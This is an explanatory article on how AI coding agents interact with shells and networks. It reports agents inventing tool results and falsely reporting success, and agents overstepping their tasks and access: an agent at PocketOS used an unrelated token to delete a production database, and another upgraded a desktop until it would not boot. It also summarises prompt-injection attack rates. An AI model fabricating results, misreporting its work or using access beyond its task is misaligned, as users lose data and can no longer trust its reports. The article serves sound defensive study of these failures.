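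A model can also make up a result when the tool really ran. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and Paturi, 2026) tested models on 1,024 tasks in which the tool always ran but never returned a usable value. It classed 14.10% of the responses as dishonest because the model either stated a value that the result couldn't support or declined and gave a made-up reason. When the tool returned the status "error", the rate was zero. When it returned "ok" with a value that was missing, corrupted or out of date, the rate reached 45.3%. Kraishan similarly found that agents notice explicit errors more reliably than altered values. A harness can reduce the risk by marking an unusable result as an error, but none of the nine agent frameworks the paper examined included instructions for the model on what to do when a tool failed.

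In Gurram's harness, the rate of invented tool use ranged from zero for GPT-4o to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. These figures are minimums, because the detection rule missed about a third of the cases that another model flagged. In a separate pilot with four OpenAI models, the rate was only slightly lower with real tools, including a Python interpreter, than with simulated ones (11.6% versus 13.8%).

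These inventions are hard to spot by reading the answers. In 306 runs of Gemini 2.0 Flash, 63.4% of the answers passed a simple text-matching check, but only 5.6% passed when Gurram checked the same runs against the tool calls and the correct results. People made similar mistakes. In a sample of 100 runs, at least two of the three human annotators accepted each of eight answers that described a plausible result although no tool had run. The annotators compared the answers with short descriptions of the tasks, as a busy user might.

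### Asking for a hash

A tester can ask for something that the model can't predict. The tester first runs two commands in their own terminal:

```
$ head -c 8 /dev/urandom > probe.bin
$ sha256sum probe.bin
```

The first command saves eight random bytes to `probe.bin`. The second prints the file's SHA-256 hash, which the tester keeps out of the prompt and away from any folder the agent can read. The tester then asks the agent for the file's hash and compares the answer with the original.

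Eight bytes are 64 bits, so the file has

2⁶⁴ = 18,446,744,073,709,551,616

possible contents. The chance of guessing them at the first attempt is about 1 in 18 quintillion, and even a billion guesses would have only about a 1 in 18 billion chance of success. Guessing the hash directly is no easier.

The agent could instead print the file's contents, which are just as hard to guess. A correct hash shows a little more, because a program must have processed the bytes as well as read them. A hash is also short, so the check works on a large file whose contents the harness would truncate. Each test needs a new file, since the model can copy an old hash from the transcript.

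A correct answer is very strong evidence that some process computed the hash from those bytes. It doesn't show which machine did so, because a copy of the file has the same hash. It doesn't show that the network is live, because hashing needs no connection. It also isn't evidence that other commands ran. An agent could hash the file correctly and then invent the result of `pytest`, so a user who cares about the tests should run them again.

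A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because a command may still have run. The agent may have hashed a file of the same name in another folder, or hashed the file's name instead of its contents. The tester needs a log to tell these mistakes from an invented answer.

### Reading the process log

A harness can log every process it starts, with the full command, working directory, start and end times and exit code. This log is better evidence than the transcript, provided that the agent can't edit it. The project folder is a poor place to keep it, because the agent's commands can usually change files there. Linux can also keep an audit record of the programs that start, including those launched by the agent's scripts, and ordinary user accounts can't normally alter that record.

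To check the example at the start of this section, the tester looks for a `pytest` process that ran in the right folder and returned zero. It should also have started after the agent's last edit, or the result may not apply to the final code. The tester also checks the full command, because `echo "14 passed"` really runs, prints the expected text and returns zero without starting any tests. An option that limits `pytest` to one easy test can also produce a real pass that is almost no evidence that the code works.

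The log shows what ran, but the tester still has to compare the output with the agent's final message. *PEN-STACK* (2026) automates this comparison for agents that plan changes to genomes. Its audit counts a number as fabricated if the agent states it as fact and no tool call produced it. The project also published the prompts, replies, tool calls and returned values for its 40 planning goals, so other people can repeat the scoring.

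Simpler matching can do worse than chance. Gurram tried a monitor that withheld an answer after repeated tool errors or when the answer contained a number that appeared in none of the tool results. With GPT-4o-mini, it withheld 186 answers to tasks that had a checkable solution. The model got 100 of those tasks wrong in a comparison run without the monitor, while withholding answers at random would have caught about 130 wrong ones. One fault was that the monitor mistook list numbering and parts of dates for unsupported results.

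### Contacting a server

Neither a hash nor a local log entry shows that data left the machine. To test for that, the tester can set up a web server with a page that has one fresh random value in its name and another in its text. The tester then asks the agent to fetch the page with `curl`, a program that transfers data over a network, and report its contents.

The model sees the first value in the prompt, so repeating it doesn't prove that the command ran. That value identifies the request in the server's log and ensures that no older copy of the page exists. The second value is only on the server. If the log shows the request and the agent reports the second value, a request reached the server and the reply came back.

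The log also records the address the request came from. An unfamiliar address may belong to a proxy, or to a web tool that runs on the model provider's computers instead of the user's. Some chat applications open links automatically to show a preview, so a request alone is weaker evidence than a request followed by the right value.

If no request arrives, the agent may have invented the page, or a sandbox may have blocked the connection while local commands ran normally. A request that does arrive shows that the agent can reach this server, but not that it can reach others, since some sandboxes allow only a few approved addresses. It also doesn't show that anything read a file on the user's disk. To test that, the tester can have the agent send the hash of `probe.bin` to the server.

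A tester can use the same method before an exercise meant to be offline. If the request arrives, the network is live, even if the prompt describes the whole system as a simulation.

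## What changes when a command reaches the network?

`mkdir report` changes the local disk, and the user can delete the directory afterward. When an agent runs `curl`, some of the effects may happen on someone else's computer. The harness can't inspect that computer or restore it to an earlier state.

### One order, from the shell to the shop

In this example, an agent orders a mug from a test shop at the made-up address `shop.example`:

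```
$ curl -i -d 'item=mug&quantity=1' https://shop.example/orders
HTTP/1.1 201 Created
Location: /orders/1042
Content-Type: application/json

{"order": 1042, "item": "mug", "quantity": 1}
```

The option `-d` supplies the data to send, and `-i` makes curl print the reply's headers, which are lines of information that precede the content. The shell starts curl like any other program, and then several things happen:

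1. curl asks the operating system for the numerical address of `shop.example`. The system may have it stored. Otherwise it asks a name server, so an outside machine may hear about the shop before any order exists.
2. curl opens a connection. The two machines exchange three short messages to confirm that each can receive data from the other.
3. The shop sends a certificate. curl checks that it belongs to `shop.example` and comes from an issuer curl trusts, and the two machines agree on encryption keys.
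4. curl sends the order in encrypted form.
5. The shop's software decrypts the order, checks it and adds a row to its database.
6. The shop sends its reply. curl decrypts and prints it, and the harness returns the text to the model as an observation.

The certificate check matters because someone who tampers with the name lookup can direct curl to the wrong machine. According to the web standard *HTTP Semantics* (RFC 9110; Fielding, 2022), `https` is meant to prevent or reveal such attacks, provided the client verifies the server's identity.

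After decryption, the request looks like this, apart from a few extra headers:

```
POST /orders HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded
Content-Length: 19

item=mug&quantity=1
```

When a command uses curl to place an order with an online shop, the order exists as soon as the shop's database saves it, even if the reply never arrives. curl's exit code describes the transfer, so it may not show whether the shop recorded the order.

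| What goes wrong | curl's exit code | Could an order exist? |
|---|---|---|
| The name lookup fails | 6 | No |
| The shop refuses the connection | 7 | No |
| The certificate fails the check | 60 | No |
| Time runs out | 28 | Yes, if the request had already left |
| The shop replies with "500 Internal Server Error" | 0 | Yes, if the error came after the row was saved |

The last row has an exit code of zero because curl received a reply. The `--fail` option makes curl treat HTTP error responses as failures.

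A language model imitating a terminal could print the same confirmation, including the order number, but no packet would go to the shop and its database would get no new row. The user's computer may still be sending data, because the chat program has to reach the model's provider. Codex, for example, calls its model with POST requests, according to Bolin. Those requests go to OpenAI, not to the shop. A user who looks up order 1042 at the real shop will find nothing, or possibly another customer's order.

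### Safe requests and repeatable requests

The first word of an HTTP request is its method, which indicates what the client wants. Fielding defines a method as safe if the client doesn't ask for or expect any change on the server, and as idempotent if several identical requests are meant to have the same effect as one.

| Request | Purpose | Safe | Idempotent |
|---|---|---|---|
| `GET /orders/1042` | Show the order | Yes | Yes |
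| `PUT /orders/1042` | Replace the order with a supplied version | No | Yes |
| `DELETE /orders/1042` | Remove the order | No | Yes |
| `POST /orders` | Place a new order | No | No |

A client can repeat an idempotent request after a broken connection without adding to its intended effect. The request can still do harm the first time, for example by deleting the wrong order.

Both properties describe what a request is supposed to do, and websites don't always comply. Fielding gives the example of an editing program that uses addresses such as `page?do=delete`. An agent that opened every link on such a site could delete pages with GET requests alone. The standard makes the site's owner responsible for preventing this. A harness that allows GET requests automatically and asks for approval before others therefore relies partly on the site to follow the standard.

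### What a read-only request leaves behind

A request that changes nothing in the shop's database usually still adds a line to the server's log. If the agent looks up a customer's orders by email address, the line might look like this:

```
203.0.113.7 [07/Oct/2026:10:15:32] "GET /orders?email=ana@example.com" 200
```

The shop's log now contains the requester's network address, the time and the customer's email address. Encryption hides the email address from other people on the network, but the shop has to decrypt the request to answer it, and the log keeps the decrypted version. If the agent puts a password in a web address, the server receives the password even if the page doesn't exist.

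GET addresses can expose identifiers and credentials. West and Aviv showed this in a 2014 study, cited in *The Silent Spill* (2026), in which they also built a tool to measure such disclosures. Fielding advises against putting sensitive information in an address because servers, proxies and browsers often log or display addresses.

Developers sometimes use POST for searches to keep the search terms out of the address, but the method then doesn't show that the request only reads data. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026), which became a proposed standard in June 2026, defines a new method that is safe and idempotent but carries the search terms in the request body. Servers are less likely to log the body than the address, but they still can.

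### The order that succeeds without a reply

The agent now orders the mug again on another day, and the connection fails just after the shop saves the order:

| Event | Orders in the shop's database | What the model reads |
|---|---|---|
| curl sends the order | 1050 | Nothing yet |
| The reply is lost | 1050 | "Operation timed out" |
| The model repeats the command | 1050 and 1051 | "201 Created", order 1051 |

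The shop now has two orders, but the transcript shows a failure followed by a success. Retrying was a good response to the missing Python command in the earlier example because that error showed that nothing had run, but a request that times out may still have gone through.

The program making the request can also cause the duplicate without involving the model. curl's `--retry` option repeats requests, including POST requests, after a timeout, and some harnesses automatically retry failed tool calls. Fielding says clients should not automatically repeat a request that isn't idempotent unless they can tell that repeating it is harmless or that the original never took effect.

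A more careful agent would list the shop's recent orders before trying again. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how well this works in a sandbox of six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. Li ran nine recent models through 25,930 episodes, most with a deliberate fault. The tasks required every action to happen exactly once.

When a write had taken effect and only the reply was lost, frontier models almost always checked before retrying, and they duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes. Weaker models duplicated it in 18%. If the original request was still on its way, the check found nothing, and the frontier models' duplicate rate rose to 56%. It was 74% when the network delivered one request twice. In that case the agent received an ordinary success message and had no reason to check.

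These rates apply only when a particular fault occurs, so they don't show how often agents place duplicate orders in everyday use. They also vary between models. For requests that take effect late, *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) cites Li's figures of 65% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 25% for GPT-6 Astra.

### Why checking isn't always enough

Li proves that checking can't always prevent duplicates when a service has no way to recognise a repeated request. Let *T* be the longest an agent waits before placing a missing order again, and let λ be the time it takes for a new order to show up in the list. Consider two possibilities after a timeout:

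- The first request is lost and will never create an order.
- The first request is delayed and will create an order after a time δ, where δ is greater than *T* + λ.

The agent gets the same information in both cases until after *T*. If it always completes the order in the first case, it must send a second request within *T*. It will then also send one in the second case, where the delayed request will create another order.

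For example, if *T* is 10 minutes and λ is 2 minutes, any request delayed by more than 12 minutes will produce a duplicate. The agent could avoid duplicates by never retrying, but then a lost order would never be resent.

Waiting works if the shop guarantees that no request can take effect more than Δ after the timeout, because the agent can then wait for Δ + λ before checking the list. Li notes that few APIs document such a limit. When some delays were very long, letting the service recognise repeats prevented more duplicates than even an hour of waiting per episode.

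### How an idempotency key prevents the second order

An idempotency key is a unique value that a client attaches to a request so that the server can recognise a retry. The agent could send one like this:

```
$ curl -i -H 'Idempotency-Key: "8e03978e-40d5-43e8-bc93-6894a57f9324"' \
    -d 'item=mug&quantity=1' https://shop.example/orders
```

*The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025) describes how a server should handle the key. The first time the server receives the key, it processes the order normally. If the same request arrives again after the order is complete, the server returns the original result without creating a second order. If the first request is still in progress, the server replies "409 Conflict". If the same key arrives with different contents, such as two mugs instead of one, it replies "422 Unprocessable Content".

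The shop has to save the key and the order together so that a crash can't leave an order without its key.

Liu and colleagues compare the possible outcomes when an agent gets a timeout and then can't find the order:

| What happened to the first request | Retry with the same key | Retry with a new key | No retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| It failed and can't take effect later | One order | One order | No order |
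| It is still in progress | One order | Two orders | One order |
| It succeeded but isn't visible yet | One order | Two orders | One order |

Only a retry with the same key produces exactly one order in every case. A retry with a new key may also produce just one, but Liu and colleagues count it as unjustified because the agent could not have known that it would.

A client can't assume that a server supports the Idempotency-Key header. Payment companies such as Stripe and Adyen already use it, but the draft standard expired in April 2026. A server may also delete keys after a while, so it can treat a very late retry as a new order.

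The client also has to send the same key when it retries. If the command contains `$(uuidgen)`, which generates a random identifier, the shell creates a new key every time the model repeats the command. If the key appears only in the transcript, compaction may remove it before the retry.

A harness can create the key instead. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes calculating the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a time period. Including the time period lets the agent buy the same mug again next month. But if the harness recalculates the key for a retry after a new period has begun, the key will be different, so it's safer to calculate it once and store it.

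Li found that giving every write operation a key, with no other changes, lowered the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. The agents used the keys in 98% of episodes. In every remaining duplicate, the agent had either left the key out of its first attempt or changed it for the retry.

Some models confuse keys more easily than others. Liu and colleagues gave models the correct key along with an invalid one. GPT-5.6 Luna retried with the correct key in only 10 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the invalid key a "Candidate recovery key", but in 39 of 40 when the prompt called it an "Alternative key string". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time. The test covered four software tasks, so it is weak evidence of how often such confusion happens in practice, but it suggests that the harness should attach the key rather than leave it to the model. In Li's experiments, a guard that did this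 reached 99% exactly-once success when every write accepted a key.

The agents' closing messages were a poor guide to whether anything had gone wrong. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported completing the task.

### Resetting the container doesn't cancel the order

Developers often run agents in containers because containers are easy to replace. If an agent damages its files, the developer can delete the container and start a new one from the original image. The new container won't have the agent's files unless they were in a folder shared with the host computer. Replacing the container doesn't undo changes the agent made on other machines. If the agent placed orders with an online shop, they remain in the shop's database. Replacing the container also doesn't recall sent emails, remove published posts or restore a database that the agent deleted through a cloud provider's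 API.

A reset can even lead to more orders. The new container has no record of the earlier purchase, so an agent given the same task will buy another mug. If a developer tests the agent 100 times on a live shop and resets the container after each run, the shop may receive 100 orders.

Li describes AgentRewind, a system that can return an agent's context and working files to an earlier point. It treats external calls as irreversible, and when the agent repeats one, it supplies the recorded result instead of sending the request again. If the call placed an order with a shop, this prevents a second order, but the first stands unless the agent sends another request to cancel it and the shop accepts. Some effects remain even then. Li counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate because the customer was still charged twice.

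### Installing a package

Network requests can also bring other people's code onto the agent's machine. When a model runs `npm install` or `pip install`, a package manager downloads the requested package from a registry, a public collection of software. It usually also downloads the package's dependencies, the other packages it needs, which may have dependencies of their own. One command can therefore install code from dozens of people the user has never heard of.

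Some of a downloaded package's code can run during installation. An npm package can include scripts that npm runs at that point if the user's settings allow it. Python packages distributed as source code may run build code, though many packages come prebuilt and don't need to. Other code runs later, when a program first uses the package.

A package's code normally runs with the same permissions as the agent's other commands. If the agent can read a password file or send data over the network, the package usually can too. A container limits what the package can reach, but passwords and access tokens inside the container are still exposed.

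The model also has to get the package's name right. A wrong name usually produces an error, but it may belong to a different package. Neither `npm install` nor `pip install` asks for confirmation before installing, so a person may not get a chance to notice the mistake unless the harness asks for approval before running the command. Agents with the right credentials can also publish packages, as one did during an evaluation in 2026, and the code then runs on the machines of people who install them.

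### When a web tool returns an old page

An agent may be able to read the shop's website with either `curl` in the shell or a separate web tool, and the two can return different versions of the same page. HTTP allows a cache to answer a GET request with a stored copy of an earlier reply, without contacting the original server. A web tool can also search a stored collection of pages instead of visiting each site.

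Bolin's example of a Codex request includes a web search tool with the setting `"external_web_access": false`. He doesn't explain the setting, but its name suggests that the tool can't visit live pages. The tool can still return text from real websites, so the model may treat outdated text as current.

An agent that uses one tool to check the work of another can be misled by an old copy of a page. If it orders a mug with curl and then reads yesterday's copy of the order page, it won't see the new order. It may conclude that the order failed and place it again. Requesting the order list directly from the shop is more reliable, although that list may lag behind the shop's database.

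An agent's tools may also have different network access. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools from MCP servers, separate programs that give an agent extra abilities, have to enforce their own limits. A failed curl request therefore doesn't show that the agent is offline.

### Instructions in the reply

The shop's reply becomes part of the transcript, and some of it may come from strangers. A customer review on a product page, for example, might tell AI agents to recommend a different product. This is prompt injection, because the model should treat the review as information about the product but may follow it as an instruction.

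The injected text in the review influences the model, which writes a command or an answer, and the harness runs any command as usual. The shop itself doesn't run anything on the agent's machine. A valid certificate doesn't help, because it identifies the shop and not the author of the review. The text can also affect later steps for as long as it stays in the transcript.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people tried to manipulate agents through emails, documents, code and other outside material. They made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and about 3.2% (8,648) succeeded. Success rates ranged across the models from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models date from 2025, so these rates may not apply to the newest ones.

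The participants were deliberately trying to find weaknesses, so an agent reading ordinary web pages should encounter successful attacks far less often. On the other hand, an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 200 would succeed is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

Real attempts aren't independent. Copies of a failed attack may all fail, while an attacker who learns from each failure may do better than this estimate. Some strategies in the competition worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models, so an attack developed against one agent may work on another.

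## How have ordinary tasks ended in destroyed data?

Agents can also do serious damage without any attacker. In 2024 an agent asked to log in to a computer left it unable to start. In 2026 an agent moving a website and another doing a routine test job deleted production databases that students or customers were using. The people affected described what happened in enough detail to follow the commands fairly closely, but their accounts have gaps and don't always agree with other versions.

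### A login that turned into an upgrade

Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wanted to connect from his laptop to his desktop computer but didn't know its address on his network. He gave the job to an agent he had written himself, a Python program that ran Bash commands from Claude and returned their output. Neowin's *Rogue AI goes Admin-mode, installs updates that the PC could never reboot* quotes his post about the result, and Slashdot's *AI Agent Promotes Itself To Sysadmin, Trashes Boot Sequence* reproduces much of a report by The Register. Together they give this order of events:

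1. The agent tried to connect with `ssh`, a program for logging in to another computer, and failed.
2. It searched the network with `nmap`, `arp` and `ping`, found the desktop and logged in.
3. It examined the system and began an upgrade with `apt`, the package manager, which included a new Linux kernel (the core of the operating system).
4. The upgrade was slow, so it looked into the delay.
5. The upgrade finished, but the machine didn't have the new kernel, so the agent edited the settings of GRUB, the program that starts the operating system.
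6. It rebooted the desktop, which then failed to start.

The agent had completed its task after the second step, but it kept going. Shlegeris had walked away and forgotten about it, and when he came back ten minutes later it had gone well beyond the task. The desktop accepted an SSH key from his laptop instead of a password, and his account could run commands as an administrator. The agent needed the login for its task but not the administrator rights.

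Someone could still have prevented the damage just before the reboot by checking the GRUB settings, because the desktop was running. Shlegeris seems to have been back by then. He wrote that he was "amused enough to just let it continue."

He hadn't repaired the machine when he spoke to The Register. According to Red Sky Alliance's *Don't Pipe an LLM Raw into /bin/bash*, a repost of the article, he expected that reinstalling the operating system would fix it, but he planned to start it from a separate disk and let the agent try to fix its mistake. A computer that won't start may still have all its files, so the system was broken but no data loss was confirmed.

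The retellings introduced some errors. Neowin's summary lists software updates among the agent's tasks that day, but the only request in the post it quotes is to connect. In Red Sky Alliance's version of the post, Shlegeris edited the GRUB settings himself, but the other two versions make clear that the agent did.

A Slashdot commenter quotes standing instructions to continue without the user's help where possible, with permission to install software without asking. The desktop's login message also showed that 227 updates were available. If the comment is accurate, the agent had general permission to install software and had just read a suggestion about what to install.

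### A missing file that came back

Terraform is a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure, such as servers and databases, from a written configuration. It keeps a state file, which lists the real resources it manages. The command `terraform plan` shows what Terraform would change, `terraform apply` makes the changes, and `terraform destroy` deletes everything in the state file.

On the evening of 26 February 2026, Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a new website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, he explains that he added the site to the Terraform setup that already ran the course platform of DataTalks.Club, his teaching community. The platform held two and a half years of homework and projects. Claude advised him to keep the two sites separate. He estimates that sharing the setup saved him $5 to $10 a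 month.

Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated all the existing infrastructure as missing, and `terraform apply` started building it again. He noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the agent, but Terraform had already created some duplicates. He then asked the agent to identify the new resources and delete only those, using the AWS command-line tool.

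While the agent did so, Grigorev copied his Terraform folder from the old computer and pointed the agent to the archive so that it could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the current state file with the old one, and Grigorev didn't notice. The agent then wrote that it would switch to `terraform destroy` because this would be cleaner than deleting the resources through AWS. That command deletes the resources listed in the state file, and the folder now held the old one.

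| Moment | What the state file listed | What `terraform destroy` would delete |
|---|---|---|
| First `plan` on the new computer | Nothing | Nothing |
| After the interrupted `apply` | The new duplicates | The duplicates |
| After the agent unpacked the archive | The course platform | The course platform and its database |

Fortune (2026) names the setup mistake on the new laptop as the root cause. The missing file did cause the duplicates, but `terraform destroy` became dangerous only when the file returned. Without the file, the command would have deleted only the duplicates.

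Grigorev could have prevented the loss at any point before the agent ran the command. A list of what Terraform was about to delete would have included the production database. He saw the agent's announcement, thought it logical and let it continue. His timeline mentions an "auto-approve" command, which in Terraform skips the usual request for confirmation.

The command deleted the database, the private network, the servers and the load balancers, which distribute traffic between servers. It also deleted the nightly snapshots, which Grigorev hadn't expected. He upgraded his AWS support plan, adding about 10% to his bill, and support staff found a snapshot he couldn't see from his account. AWS restored the database about 24 hours after the deletion. One table contained 1,943,200 rows.

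In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev says he was running Claude Code with its permission checks off, and had told it not to touch production and to show him a list before deleting anything. Neither the interview nor the post mentions whether he saw such a list. The two accounts also differ slightly on how the command came to run. In the interview, the agent suggests `terraform destroy` and he agrees, while in the post, it announces the command and he doesn't intervene.

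### One API call at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a version of the system for testing. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes what happened when the agent found credentials that didn't match.

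The agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage, at the company's cloud provider, Railway. For this it needed an API token, a secret string that identifies the sender of a request. It found one in a file unrelated to its task and used `curl` to send Railway a POST request with this instruction:

```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

The volume held the production database. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he says nobody there knew it could also delete volumes.

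Railway's dashboard delayed volume deletions by 48 hours, but the agent sent its request through the API, which carried out deletions immediately and offered no way to undo them. Resetting the agent's own machine couldn't restore the data, because the volume was on Railway's servers.

PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the rest of the data soon afterwards, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's message of 27 April announcing the recovery.

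Railway published its own account, by Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It differs from Crane's on two technical points.

Crane wrote that deleting the volume also deleted its backups, and he quoted a warning about this from Railway's documentation. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters. Crane's conclusion was reasonable at the time, because he wrote it before the recovery, when Railway still couldn't tell him whether the data could be recovered.

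They also disagree about the token. Crane claims every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including tokens for a single project or environment, and writes that this one had access to the whole account. He concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice between them obvious. The two may partly be talking about different limits, because Crane wanted a token that could manage domains but not delete storage, while the project and environment limits restrict where a token works. A token limited to the production environment might still have been able to delete the production volume.

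TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that PocketOS had allowed the agent to work with production-level access. The agent did have that access, but Crane says it had a task in staging and found the production access by itself.

### Four causes

| Possible cause | Shlegeris | Grigorev | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong belief about the system | None clearly documented | That the state file listed only duplicates | Possibly that the volume belonged only to staging |
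| Credentials broader than the task | Administrator rights for a login | Power to delete production while removing duplicates | A token for domains that could delete storage |
| No stopping point | The agent continued after logging in | No effective check before `terraform destroy` | The API deleted at once |
| Unenforced written rules | None known that prohibited the upgrade | An instruction to leave production alone, according to the interview | Rules against destructive commands |

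Grigorev's case is the clearest example of a wrong belief, because he describes his own. It is harder to tell what the model got wrong. The agent had unpacked the archive itself, so unless compaction had removed that step, the transcript contained a clue that Grigorev missed. At PocketOS, the only evidence of a wrong belief is the agent's later explanation.

In all three cases the agent had more access than its task required, but the excess wasn't equally easy to avoid. Shlegeris could have used an account without administrator rights for this login, although he regularly used the agent for administrative work. At PocketOS, the power to delete a production volume went far beyond what managing domains required. Grigorev's agent needed permission to delete the duplicates, but his production system was in the same AWS account and Terraform setup. He would have had to separate the projects, as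 Claude had suggested, before he could narrow the agent's access.

Shlegeris thought he could have prevented the problem by telling the agent to stop once it finished its task. That might have worked, but only if the model recognised that it had finished. A person can also be too far away to stop an agent. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes Meta's director of AI safety, whose OpenClaw agent began mass-deleting her inbox. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. A nine-second deletion would have finished before she got there.

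The rules at PocketOS were text in the model's prompt, and Crane concludes that such prompts are "advisory, not enforcing." The agent later quoted a rule that prohibited destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user asked for them. It had deleted the volume with `curl`, not git, so a program that enforced this rule literally would have allowed the request. A human colleague would probably have understood that the rule was also meant to protect production data.

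Rules that software is supposed to enforce can fail as well. Crane reports that in December 2025 a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team attributed the failure to a bug in the mode meant to restrict the agent.

Excess credentials seem to matter most of these causes. A model can misread a system or ignore an instruction without harming production if its credentials don't give it access there. This is the main argument for narrower credentials, and for approval steps when an agent needs dangerous ones.

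### Was the model or the infrastructure at fault?

The PocketOS incident gives the strongest reason to blame the model. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, but it took a token from an unrelated file and used it to delete a volume without checking what the volume contained. It could have stopped and reported the mismatch instead. Better infrastructure would have limited the damage, but the agent's actions would still have been unwise. Shlegeris's agent also went beyond its task, though its standing instructions may have encouraged it to.

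Grigorev doesn't blame Claude, because the model had recommended the safer setup and he let it run the command that did the damage. But he adds that if he had been working by hand, he would never have unpacked his production state into that folder and then run `terraform destroy`. So the agent made a mistake in handling the archive, even though he was responsible for supervising it.

Crane put most of the blame on Cursor and Railway and deferred the question of the model's responsibility. He argued that choosing a better model would not solve the problem, because he was already using Anthropic's flagship. He had reason to emphasise his suppliers' failures, since PocketOS had stored the token and had to answer to its customers. Abdelwahab, writing for the company that ran the API, gave more attention to how agents misinterpret tasks, but acknowledged that the API would have treated the same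 request from an ordinary deployment script the same way. A faulty script with that token could therefore also have deleted the volume.

Infrastructure therefore explains the size of the loss better than the model does, while the model's choices explain why the deletion happened at all. Some made-up numbers show why the distinction matters. Suppose an agent sends a disastrous command in one task out of 10,000, and a company gives it 12,000 tasks a year. If the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is

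1 − 0.9999¹²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70, or 70%.

A model that makes half as many such mistakes lowers this to 45%. If the provider instead delays every deletion by 48 hours, mistakes are just as frequent, but the company can undo any it notices in that time. Railway made this change to its API within days of the incident. A better model still helps, particularly with actions that no provider can reverse, but a company that relies on the model alone should expect to lose data eventually.

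### What a model's confession can show

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent for its reasons. The agent listed its failures, including "I guessed instead of verifying," and wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane and many headline writers treated this reply as a confession.

The model wrote its reply from the transcript, which now ended with Crane's request for an explanation. It had no record of the computation that had produced the `curl` command. Another model, or a person, could have read the same transcript and written much the same confession without having issued the command.

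Parts of the reply are still useful because someone can check them. The transcript can show whether the agent opened Railway's documentation before it sent the request, and whether the prompt contained the rules it quoted. The claim that it "guessed" is less useful because, even if correct, it is the explanation anyone would suggest after seeing a deletion with no checks before it. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* similarly notes that such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the current conversation. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* warns that some details of the incident come from the chatbot.

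The wording of the question also affects the model's explanation. A user who has just lost a database and asks the agent to explain itself invites an apology. If the user instead asked what was wrong with Railway's API, the same model would probably write about missing confirmations. One could test the explanations by asking the model many times from the same transcript, with different wording. Conflicting explanations couldn't all be right, but agreement would be only modest support, since the model might produce the same plausible story every time.

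Anything the model wrote before the deletion, such as a note that it was about to remove a staging volume, would be better evidence because it was already in the transcript when the model wrote the command. It still might not give the full reason.

Similar caution applies to users' descriptions of an agent's motives. Shlegeris wrote that his agent "got impatient" with `apt`. He could observe only that it investigated a slow upgrade, which a patient administrator might also have done.

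### What collections of incidents leave out

The OECD's AI incident monitor has an entry on the PocketOS case, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The entry's AI-generated summary, dated 27 April, reports the deletion of all backups and significant data loss but doesn't mention the recovery that Crane announced that day. A count of permanent losses based on such summaries would wrongly include this case.

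Even accurate summaries wouldn't show how often agents destroy data, because a collection of incidents leaves out the tasks that went well. Ten deletions would be alarming in 100,000 tasks and remarkably few in a billion, but the list of incidents would look the same. A growing list might mean that agents had become more dangerous, or just that more people were using them.

Publicly reported cases are also unusual. A founder who loses a production database may write about it, but few people write about an agent that deleted a folder they had already backed up. Companies may keep serious losses quiet to avoid alarming customers. It is therefore hard to tell whether an estimate of the risk of an ordinary task based on public counts would be too high or too low.

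Polls have a related problem. In the week of Crane's post, the programmer Sutter asked his readers in *Poll* whether they had seen AI agents do harm. People who have seen a disaster are more likely to answer, and several colleagues may report the same one. Such a poll also counts people rather than tasks.

Individual cases show how a failure can happen. Grigorev's account establishes that deleting a managed database on AWS can also delete the snapshots its owner was relying on, and one such case is a good reason to check a backup.

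To estimate a rate, researchers would need to check every session in a known set for destructive commands, including the sessions nobody complained about. Zhu and colleagues recorded a known set of everyday sessions, but they did so to study computing costs. Even if 3,000 independent sessions contained no destructive deletion, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at the 95% confidence level. A company that ran 1,000 sessions a day at that rate would have about one such deletion every day.

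## What happened when models took live systems for a simulation?

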